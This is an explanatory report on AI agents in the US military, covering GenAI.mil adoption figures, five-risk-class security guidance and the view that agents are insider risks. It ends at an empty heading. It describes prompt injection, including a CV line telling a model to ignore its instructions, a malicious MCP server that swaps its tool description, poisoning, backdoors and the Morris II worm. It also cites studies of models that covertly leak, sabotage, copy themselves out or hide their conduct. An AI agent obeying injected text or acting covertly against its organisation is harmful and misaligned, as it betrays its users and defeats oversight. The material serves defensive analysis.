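# AI agents in armed forces: the security threats they create and whether they can be trusted

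## AI agents in armed forces and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal for a user by choosing steps and acting through other software, with little or no supervision of each step. The US armed forces adopted agents on a large scale in 2026, mostly for staff paperwork and increasingly for work on their computer networks. In June 2025, when *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) reviewed the subject for the Pentagon, the term "agentic AI" had been widely used for only about six months, and the review's search of US military websites found no mention of "agentic warfare". Ten months later, Pentagon staff had built more than 100,000 agents.

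### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so the agent also needs tools, which are other programs it can call, such as a search function or an email client. It also has data sources (shared drives, databases, web pages) and a memory, which carries results from one step or one day to the next. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent may use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes much the same parts. It adds triggers, which are conditions that set an agent to work without a new request, and the ability of some agents to create further agents to handle parts of a job.

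A staff estimate, which is a formal account of what an operation will require, shows how the parts work together. Drafting these estimates is among the most popular jobs for agents on the Pentagon's system, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent how much fuel and how many trucks a battalion needs to reach a training area. The agent's software combines the request with the builder's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes all of it to the model. The model responds with a first step, which is to search the shared drive for the latest vehicle report. The software confirms that the agent has permission to use the drive, runs the search, and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The report lacks data on one company, so the model calls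 for an older report to fill the gap. The agent repeats these steps for fuel rates and road limits until there is enough material for a draft. It then saves the draft and, if it has permission, emails it to the other staff sections.

Nobody told the agent to use the older report. Choices like that make an agent useful, but they are easy to miss because the officer receives a finished draft and may never notice that one company's numbers are three months old. The agent's permissions do not depend on the model's choices, so they limit what any error can do if the surrounding software enforces them properly.

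### Chatbots, decision-support systems and agents

A chatbot only provides answers. According to MeriTalk, Army recruiters use one named Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a fixed set of approved Army documents to tell them which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. The recruiter then processes the waiver, whereas an agent with the right permissions could fill it in and submit it.

A decision-support system gives a person a recommendation or assessment but takes no action itself. Maven, a Pentagon project that dates from 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The analysts and their commanders decide what to do next. An agent differs from such a system in that it takes the action itself, whatever the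 stakes, so a decision-support system can matter far more than an agent that files travel forms.

Labels are a poor guide to whether a military system is an agent. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a planning project that Scale AI promoted as agentic warfare. But the contract announcement that Friar and Payne quote describes software that generates courses of action and runs wargames for human planners, which is decision support. Being an agent is also a matter of degree, which Friar and Payne measure by the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, the system's adaptability, and how far it executes tasks independently.

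### What is in use

The Pentagon's main AI platform is GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026. The office behind the platform, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has since been renamed the Superintelligence Office. The new name reflects a change of vocabulary across the federal government and leaves the office's mission unchanged, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

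GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (the Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Officials say that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform existed. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. The next day Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said that up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. At least one of these figures is imprecise, because the number of weekly users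 cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform. An earlier claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also imprecise. He said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Mazol's figure of half a million is the better estimate of how many people use the platform as a regular part of their work.

Most of those people are chatting with a model rather than using an agent. Agents arrived in March 2026, when Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the platform. A user describes a task in ordinary language and gets an agent for it without writing code (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). In less than five weeks, users built over 103,000 agents and ran 1.1 million sessions, the official told Breaking Defense. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had been used about eleven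 times. At the mid-April rate of 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent was used less than twice a week. Since a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, a large share of the 103,000 probably sat idle. By late June the Department of War (2026) was counting "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but because agents are so easy to make, that total is weak evidence of how much work they do.

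Many of these agents do simple work, too. Kelly's examples include drafting award submissions and project checklists, which a chatbot could also do. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes more ambitious agents that perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and are shared by their builder with a whole team. An officer on that team may depend on standing instructions that a colleague wrote and the officer has never read.

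GenAI.mil runs on unclassified networks. Its models are authorised at Impact Level 5, which Vincent explains is the highest level for non-public, sensitive but unclassified data. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information even more tightly. This is in tension with the five countries' joint guidance, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote that guidance.

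An AI system's output may also be more sensitive than the classification level of its inputs suggests. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of military weakness that was not in any of the source documents.

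Some agents do work closer to operations. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. A second agent, for the White House task force on the football World Cup, cut the time needed for a spot report (a short account of an event on the ground) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the team that built the agents, and neither measures accuracy.

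Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, began developing agents for a few specialist roles in April 2026 and has since planned a full cyber protection team of agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and that for now a human remains in the loop on all of the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Army was also about to award a contract for software that responds to intruders by itself within limits set by human operators. Agents for battle management are further off. They are the subject of a project called Agent Network in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

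### Three questions inside "can it be trusted?"

People who ask whether an AI agent can be trusted may be asking whether it is competent, who controls it, or how far its users rely on it. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. According to GAO's summary, however, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI treats trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption, which implies that more trust is always better.

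An agent is competent if it gets the task right often enough under the conditions in which people will use it. For the staff estimate, that means getting the fuel figure right even when the vehicle report is incomplete. There is little public evidence of this. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and considered it their best in five years. The team was judging its own report, and Glassman also said not to expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains in efficiency.

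Control is whether the agent serves its user and nobody else. Here the language of security applies. A security threat is anyone or anything able to harm an organisation's information, systems or operations. Several threats to agents have names of their own:

- Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in material that an agent reads cause it to serve the attacker.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or consults, so that its later outputs are wrong or favour the attacker.
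- A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears.
- A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. A clerk with no right to see medical records might get them by asking an agent that has it.

Two older rules of computer security limit the harm. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its current task needs. Zero trust means checking every request for access, wherever it comes from.

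An agent can also fail its user with no enemy involved. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. In the joint guidance's example, an agent told to maximise a system's running time disables security updates because they require a restart. Insider risk is the broader chance that someone or something with authorised access harms the organisation, deliberately or not. Armed forces first applied the idea to people, such as a spy in the planning staff or a tired sergeant who emails the wrong file. Whether an agent belongs in the same category is disputed.

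Reliance concerns the people who use the agent. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Suppose the agent gets 90 fuel figures in 100 right and the logistics officer, working by hand, gets 80. An officer who redoes every figure ends up with ten fewer correct figures, which is algorithm aversion. An officer who accepts every figure gets 90 right, but still shows automation bias if there were signs that some of the other ten were wrong and the officer accepted them anyway. The officer does best by catching the agent's errors and leaving its correct figures alone, which takes a skill quite different from a general attitude of trust or suspicion. Judging whether officers rely on an agent too much therefore requires knowing how often the agent is right and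 how often they would be right without it.

Officials tend to answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Asked about safeguards, the official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the Impact Level 5 authorisation as proof of rigorous security controls for handling the department's information. That is evidence about only part of control, since a secure network can still host an agent that gets the fuel wrong. Human approval, a requirement that a person authorise an agent's action before it takes effect, is also meant to keep control, but its value depends on reliance, because an officer who approves everything adds delay without adding protection.

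### Four views of the danger

The five countries' security agencies put control first. They see an agent as software that an enemy can take over, so they think it should have little access and few important tasks. Others agree that access is the problem but focus on the agent's own conduct. They want armed forces to vet and watch an agent as they would an employee with a badge and a login. Writers concerned with how people rely on agents see the main weakness in officers who defer to a machine's judgement, which network security would not fix. Unlike all three groups, some officials want agents to have more authority sooner. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, argued in the spring of 2026 that adversaries could overtake the military if it does not move fast, and that it cannot take five to ten years to bring in something new.

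A reader could hold two or three of these positions at once. They differ on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: whether defenders can block hostile instructions or only limit the damage; whether agents misuse their access outside staged tests, and whether vetting would reveal it; whether officers trust machines too much or too little, and whether training changes that; and whether human approval can keep pace once agents take part in military operations.

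## The view that an agent is software an enemy can take over

Six cyber security agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. It was the partnership's first guidance specifically on agents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". An agent runs on software and hardware and communicates over networks, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT. The agencies conclude that organisations should protect agents within their existing security programmes rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline.

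There is a strong practical case for this view. An armed force already employs people who control logins, monitor networks and respond to intrusions, and it cannot wait for a new profession to form while its staff build agents by the thousand. Rules such as least privilege also work without any theory of how a model reaches its decisions. Agents do give attackers more ways in than ordinary software does. Ordinary software accepts input through channels its designers chose, but an agent may read web pages, emails and files from strangers and call tools that other companies wrote.

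Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point take much the same view in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), which covers agents that attack and defend computer networks. They begin with an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which someone used its model Claude to break into several networks at once with little human direction. They expect armed forces to feel pressure to field agents before dealing with the agents' weaknesses, because enemies can use agents too.

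### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For an agent, the sequence contains the builder's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read. Prompt injection exploits the lack of a firm boundary between these parts. An attacker with access to the agent can type hostile instructions directly. The more common worry is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never touches the system leaves hostile instructions where the agent will later read them.

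*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The system sends a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV itself. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as text, and may follow either.

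Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a box for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has nowhere to put such a barrier. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which may make an attack less likely to work, but the model still processes the labels and the text in the same way, as tokens. Dotterrer and colleagues agree, and note that in conventional computers, hardware separates code from data.

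Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers in which a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and an Amazon cloud account key to an outside address. The assistant's default settings listed the receiving service as permitted, so the rule that might have stopped the transfer allowed it.

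Outside text also reaches GenAI.mil. Its Gemini tool checks its answers against stored Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and some service members have complained that this could corrupt its output. An attacker might be able to get text to the tool just by publishing a web page that Google indexes. The effect would depend on whether the model followed instructions in that text and what it was able to do.

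Prompt injection matters most when the agent can do something that the attacker cannot. An agent tricked into using its access for someone who lacks that access is called a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example that needs no hidden text. An organisation has an agent that installs software updates and can change almost any file on the organisation's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete these logs, which may be evidence of an intrusion, but the agent has the necessary access and deletes them.

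The system in this example checks the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. In conventional software, a programmer can add the missing check. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks no check can remove the risk entirely. Part of the difficulty is that the request an agent acts on may come from text in a document, which has no login to check.

### Compromised tools and stolen identities

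Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, each described in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result as text. Whoever controls the server can therefore insert text into the model's input through both the description and the result.

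*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which the US National Security Agency released three weeks after the joint guidance, describes a demonstration with WhatsApp. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages, which the agent could access through the trusted server. To get past inspection, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the server's second use.

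A user who approves a server once may therefore be approving something that will change. The NSA warns that servers can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without asking the user again. It also found that many implementations omit authentication and many keep minimal logs or none. Some contain a much older kind of flaw, which lets text from outside reach a part of the computer that runs commands. An attacker can use this to take control of a server. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that the attacker can then add tools, collect confidential data through tool calls and give instructions to any agent that uses the server.

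Attackers can also put hostile code into the add-ons that people install. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is a submission to the US standards agency NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. It cites the security firm Koi, which examined about 10,700 add-ons in an open marketplace called ClawHub and found that 824 of them, nearly 8%, were malicious or unauthorised. An armed force can avoid most of these by allowing only approved add-ons, but a corrupted update to an approved product is harder to avoid. In July 2025 an update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, contained a prompt that told the agent to delete files and cloud data, according to Help Net Security. Amazon released a fix two days later.

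An attacker who steals an agent's identity can bypass the model. Agents prove who they are to other programs with secret keys or tokens, which work like passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that theft is easier when an organisation never changes the keys, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. With a stolen key, the attacker can send commands in the agent's name. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the commands do not pass through the model. MCP servers that require authorisation use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and the core specification does not require these tokens to expire.

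### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning can begin long before anyone uses the system. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), an earlier article from the Army Cyber Institute, imagines a US system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles from photographs. The enemy expects this and paints a red star on every vehicle that the Americans are likely to photograph, so the system learns to associate the star with enemy vehicles. When war comes, the enemy leaves the stars off and the system misses the vehicles. The enemy could also paint red stars on civilian vehicles so that the system mistakes civilians for combatants. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* compares this to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead the Germans about where to expect the invasion of 1944.

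A backdoor can survive testing because the testers may never try its trigger, which can be as simple as a phrase. FDD points out that federal agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractor documents, any of which could contain the trigger. It adds that Chinese state hackers have used backdoors extensively and cites BRICKSTORM, which went unnoticed for a long time. But BRICKSTORM was a backdoor in ordinary business infrastructure. It is good evidence of the hackers' skill and patience, but it doesn't show whether they have planted anything in an AI model.

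In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Maj. Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison the data used in the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. He thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer who works on the system. He says poisoned data would make misidentification more likely but wouldn't guarantee it. He also considers the United States particularly vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because its military AI relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data.

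Conti and the Army Cyber Institute authors are writing about the data that a model learns from. An agent also consults documents as it works, so an attacker can corrupt those instead, which takes less time and requires no access to the training process. Some of this material will contain hidden instructions, and if the agent saves them to its memory, they can affect later sessions with other users. The material can also be false without containing any instructions. If someone changes the number of trucks in a vehicle report, a filter that looks for hostile instructions will not detect the change, and the agent will calculate the wrong amount of fuel.

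### How a failure spreads between agents

An attack can spread when one agent accepts another's output without checking it. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a text-based worm (a program that copies itself from system to system). An email containing a malicious prompt reaches an AI email assistant, which stores the email in a database that it consults when writing. The assistant later retrieves the prompt and writes new emails that contain both the prompt and sensitive information. If the recipients use similar assistants, the process can start again.

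FDD fears that corrupted instructions will spread through a group of connected agents faster than any person can detect or stop them. Morris II makes the mechanism credible. The speed of a real attack would depend on how many agents read one another's output and what each is allowed to do with it. If every agent in a headquarters worked alone for one officer, a hijacked agent's text would have to get past a person before it reached another agent. The danger grows as staffs link agents directly to save officers time.

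### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case that combines several of these routes. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and communicate with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only once, when the agent goes into service. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop checking it.

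The attacker compromises a minor tool that everyone considered low-risk in the agent's workflow, without breaking into the financial system or the agent itself. Through this tool, the attacker gains all of the agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments with carefully worded requests. The scenario does not specify the exact technique. The tool may have run with the agent's own credentials, or it may have returned text that the agent followed as instructions.

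No alarm sounds, because the log records which account took each action, and the agent's account has permission to approve payments. Every entry is accurate and looks normal. An investigator trying to learn why the agent approved a certain payment won't find the reason in the log unless someone arranged to record what the agent had read beforehand.

The same thing could happen in a military headquarters. Suppose a brigade's staff builds an agent that reads incoming reports and prepares a morning summary for the commander. The reports come from the brigade's own units, allied forces and contractors. The agent can send email and read a shared drive that holds readiness figures. The staff connects a translation tool for the allied reports. Nobody worries about the tool because it cannot reach the drive or the email system.

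An attacker takes over the translation tool, which has no access to anything sensitive, and adds an instruction to one report. The instruction is for the agent, which does have access, to include a certain battalion's readiness figures when it acknowledges a contractor's message. If the model follows the instruction, the log will show that the agent translated a report, opened a readiness file and sent an acknowledgement, as it does every morning.

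Moving this agent to a classified network would make theft harder, because the attacker would need a way to get the figures out. It would help less against sabotage, because outside text would still come in with the reports, and an instruction to leave something out of the summary would work without a channel back to the attacker. The commander could receive a summary that reads normally but doesn't mention a damaged bridge.

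### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Class | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker uses its identity | The procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | Builders add unvetted components, check permissions only at start-up or fail to separate agents from one another | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support system, exploits permissions that nobody has rechecked, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
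| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way, or someone manipulates it into causing harm | The update agent that deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread errors and attacks | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is under strain, accept one another's invented results, and then select a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show where the error began |

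The classes overlap. The procurement case appears under privilege, but it also involves a badly chosen component and a misleading log. The list is more useful for finding possible problems than for classifying incidents afterwards. The behaviour class also covers more than enemy takeover, since it includes misconduct that no attacker caused.

Accountability may be the hardest class for existing practice to handle. Investigators can often reproduce a conventional software failure by repeating the same input, but an agent may act differently on an identical prompt. Its logs can also be enormous and repetitive, and some of its tools may operate outside the organisation's monitoring.

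### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues doubt that armed forces can deal with such problems one at a time. They call the widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly a "control deficit", and they argue that it persists because of a loop. Operators do not trust agents because agents have technical weaknesses, including the routes of attack above. Organisations therefore delay using them, and policymakers never gain the experience they need to write good rules. Without those rules, advances reach adversaries as easily as defenders. Adversaries then adopt agents, and defenders come under pressure to do the same despite the technical weaknesses.

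The paper concludes that work on any one part will fail without progress on the others. It calls for researchers to make agents' decisions easier for operators to understand, which should build the trust needed for wider use and better rules. At the same time, it calls for better tests of dangerous capabilities and for arrangements that give trusted users, such as military cyber units, access to models with fewer restrictions.

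This argument rests on expert judgement. The team developed it in weekly meetings over three months, drawing on published research, their own experience and anonymous specialists. The Pentagon's record supports it only in part. The rush to build agents on GenAI.mil is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust holds back adoption, although those agents mostly do paperwork. Army Cyber Command, whose work is closer to the paper's subject, has been more cautious. The loop also predicts both hesitation and haste, so almost any pace of adoption would seem to confirm it.

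Some fixes also work by themselves. If the organisation in the procurement case stopped the agent from approving payments, its money would be safer regardless of operators' trust, national policy or the enemy's abilities. The paper also recommends fixes of this kind for flaws in MCP servers, namely checking inputs, limiting privileges and writing secure code, all of which are older than modern AI.

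### Does any of this need a new discipline?

Most of the failures in the agencies' scenarios are familiar. An auditor who knew nothing about language models could have noticed that the procurement agent had too much access and that nobody had reviewed that access since the first day. Stolen keys and corrupted add-ons were problems long before agents. FDD likewise thinks existing standards need updating but sees no need for "a new security philosophy".

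Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. When a sergeant logs in with valid credentials, the security system treats the actions that follow as what the sergeant intends. An enemy who wants the sergeant's access has to steal it or recruit the sergeant. An agent with valid credentials and untouched code can still follow an enemy's instructions because of text it read a minute earlier. The agencies' recommended safeguards include a cryptographic check that an agent is running unmodified code, but an agent compromised by prompt injection would pass that check.

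Separation of duties has a similar weakness. Requiring two officials to approve a payment works because a fraudster must deceive or corrupt both. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. But if the agents use the same model and read the same document, one instruction hidden in it may hijack them all.

The NSA put it more bluntly in its own paper on MCP, writing that agents introduce "novel and systemic risks that established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address". Its examples are agents that call new tools while they run, agents that treat one another's output as valid, and information that leaks from one task into another. FDD identifies assumptions in particular NIST standards that fail for agents. SP 800-160, a standard on systems engineering, was written for software that does exactly what its programmers told it to. SP 800-53, the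 main catalogue of federal security controls, assumes that an organisation can trace each action to a specific actor, which becomes difficult once agents create other agents.

The agencies are right that existing security staff should handle agents. The staff's methods can limit what a hijacked agent can do, but are much weaker at showing in advance that nobody can hijack it. The agencies write that the limits of current tests can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A security office that certifies an agent as it would a payroll program therefore claims more assurance than its tests can support.

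To fill the gap, both the agencies and FDD turn to engineering methods that cover a whole system. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions between components that may each be working correctly. FDD prefers a method from Idaho National Laboratory in which an organisation identifies the outcomes it cannot accept and then redesigns the system to rule them out. It argues that most failures of agents are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD gives no count of incidents to support "most", but the procurement agent fits the description. For the brigade's agent, the staff would start with the unacceptable outcome, the commander acting on a false summary, and would then have to decide which reports a person must still read in full.

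## The view that an agent is an insider and should be vetted like one

An agent that reads a brigade's files and sends email in the brigade's name has access that an outside attacker would need to steal. Some security writers conclude that armed forces should vet such an agent before granting it access and monitor it afterwards, as they would an employee with a clearance. The Five Eyes agencies also worry about agents that misbehave with no attacker involved, but they treat this as one class of risk in an IT system. Those who hold the insider view consider it the central problem, and think the people who vet staff have as much to contribute as the people who run networks.

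AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, published an early version of this view in *AI as an Insider Threat*, a response to a May 2024 magazine article. In it, Shaun Rieth, a retired Air Force cyber operator, warned that AI "is rapidly becoming an insider". His reasons were poisoned training data and insecure suppliers, so he was still describing software that an enemy had corrupted. Later versions of the argument apply even when no enemy has tampered with the software.

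### Personnel security, official definitions and counterintelligence

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts from the practice of vetting and monitoring people whom an organisation trusts with access. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful conduct betrays the organisation's trust, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also argue that most of the features security staff already use to describe human insiders apply to AI systems, though the causes are very different. They do not claim that an AI system works like a human mind.

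| Feature | Human insider | AI insider, according to Martin and Mercer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acts deliberately or unwittingly | Intent, if the word applies, lies in the design, the instructions or the goal, or emerges in ways nobody planned |
| Outside influence | A foreign state or criminal group may recruit, direct or coerce the person | An outsider may manipulate or direct the system |
| Timing | Most known insiders turn after joining | May arrive with the problem, or acquire it through new data, edited instructions or interference |
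| Access | Tends to grow as people change jobs and keep old permissions | Tends to be larger from the start, because organisations use AI to process large volumes of data |
| Physical reach | Can sabotage equipment or attack people | Acts mostly through other systems, though robots and drones are changing this |
| Accountability | Can face punishment | Nobody agrees on who should answer for the harm |
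| Evidence | More than a century of research on human behaviour | No comparable body of research |

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* on the US government's definition of an insider threat. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Since 2012 US policy has defined the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition requires access and harm but not malice, so it covers an employee who leaves secret papers on a train.

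Pistillo and colleagues match what models have done in research settings to official categories of insider misconduct. A model that secretly reports its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders would be making an unauthorised disclosure if the information were classified. Tampering with a task could count as sabotage, and a model that copied itself to an outside computer might be stealing government property. They conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose.

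*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) treats AI agents as a problem for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies, including those inside one's own service. Melissa Graves, who heads the intelligence and security studies department at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, worries less about stolen files than about agents that help decide what analysts read and how they interpret it. Such an agent could do serious damage without leaking anything. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency's analytic platforms would include AI co-workers that help draft key judgments.

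### The argument step by step

The three versions share an argument that can be set out as follows:

1. An insider is anyone or anything with authorised access that could use it to cause harm, knowingly or not.
2. Armed forces and intelligence agencies give AI agents authorised access to sensitive information and systems.
3. An agent can use this access in ways its organisation did not intend, even if no outsider interferes.
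4. Tests of accuracy and checks on network security will not reliably reveal such misuse.
5. Methods for managing human insiders, suitably adapted, would reduce the risk.
6. Therefore, armed forces should vet agents before giving them access and keep watching them afterwards.

Premise 1 changes the official definition, which assumes that an insider is a human being. The change needs a limit, because a payroll program with a bug has authorised access and causes harm unwittingly, but nobody would send it for vetting. Graves reserves counterintelligence for systems that have trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees or believes, and whose workings are hard to inspect. An agent that decides which vehicle report to use has some discretion, unlike the payroll program.

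Premise 2 is truer of some agents than of others. An agent that drafts award submissions has little access worth misusing. Pistillo and colleagues write that models already operate on Pentagon networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle classified information, but the press release they cite announced agreements to deploy them there. A model on a classified network may also be only a chatbot, which can mislead its reader but cannot send a file to anyone. The argument therefore applies to only some of today's military AI, though it will apply to more as the Pentagon gives agents more sensitive work.

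The weak form of premise 3 is hard to deny, because it counts unwitting harm, such as an agent emailing the wrong file by mistake. The strong form is that an agent may pursue a goal its organisation never gave it and hide what it is doing. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence for this comes mainly from staged experiments, and they acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in real use. Ordinary supervision can catch many mistakes, whereas an agent that hid its conduct would call for something closer to counterintelligence. An organisation can therefore accept that agents make mistakes without having to treat them as possible spies.

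Premise 4 holds for detection, since an agent can send accurate readiness figures to the wrong person over a secure network. But least privilege can prevent some misuse that nobody would detect. Vetting and monitoring matter most when an agent needs dangerous access to do its job.

Premise 5 is the weakest step. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline in which many methods rest on limited evidence, and they report that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto of the security firm Hoxhunt compares monitoring people to finding "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone under observation is an authorised user doing a real job. The same methods might work better on agents, which testers can examine far more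 thoroughly than people, but that would need separate evidence. The argument makes a good case for scrutinising agents with sensitive access, but a much weaker one for doing so with the methods that armed forces use on people.

### A wrong answer, a hacked system and a trusted system

Graves separates counterintelligence from problems that other specialists already handle. If the agent writes in the brigade's morning summary that a battalion has 400 trucks when the report lists 40, that is a wrong answer, and testers can measure how often this happens by comparing summaries with their sources. A hijacked translation tool that keeps a damaged bridge out of the summary is a hacked system, and cyber security staff know how to look for the intrusion.

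Now suppose that nobody attacks and every sentence in the summary is true. The agent gives less weight to contractors' reports, perhaps because they are short and badly written, and seldom includes them in the summary. For three weeks contractors have reported that local drivers refuse to use the northern road, but the commander never reads this and plans a supply convoy along it. A check of the summary's facts would find no error and a security audit would find no intruder, even though a trusted system has shaped what the headquarters sees.

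A suspicious officer can check a false number in a summary, but can find an omission only by reading the original reports, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The damage is also harder to repair because, as Graves points out, a company can patch its model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate. The brigade would have to find out which summaries left out the contractors' reports and what the commander decided after reading them.

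Testers could mark a summary wrong for what it omits, but only if they agreed beforehand on what it should contain. Unlike a fuel calculation, which has a correct figure, a summary of a morning's intelligence may have no agreed answer to check it against, and experienced officers may disagree about which reports matter until events show who was right.

### What the spy cases show

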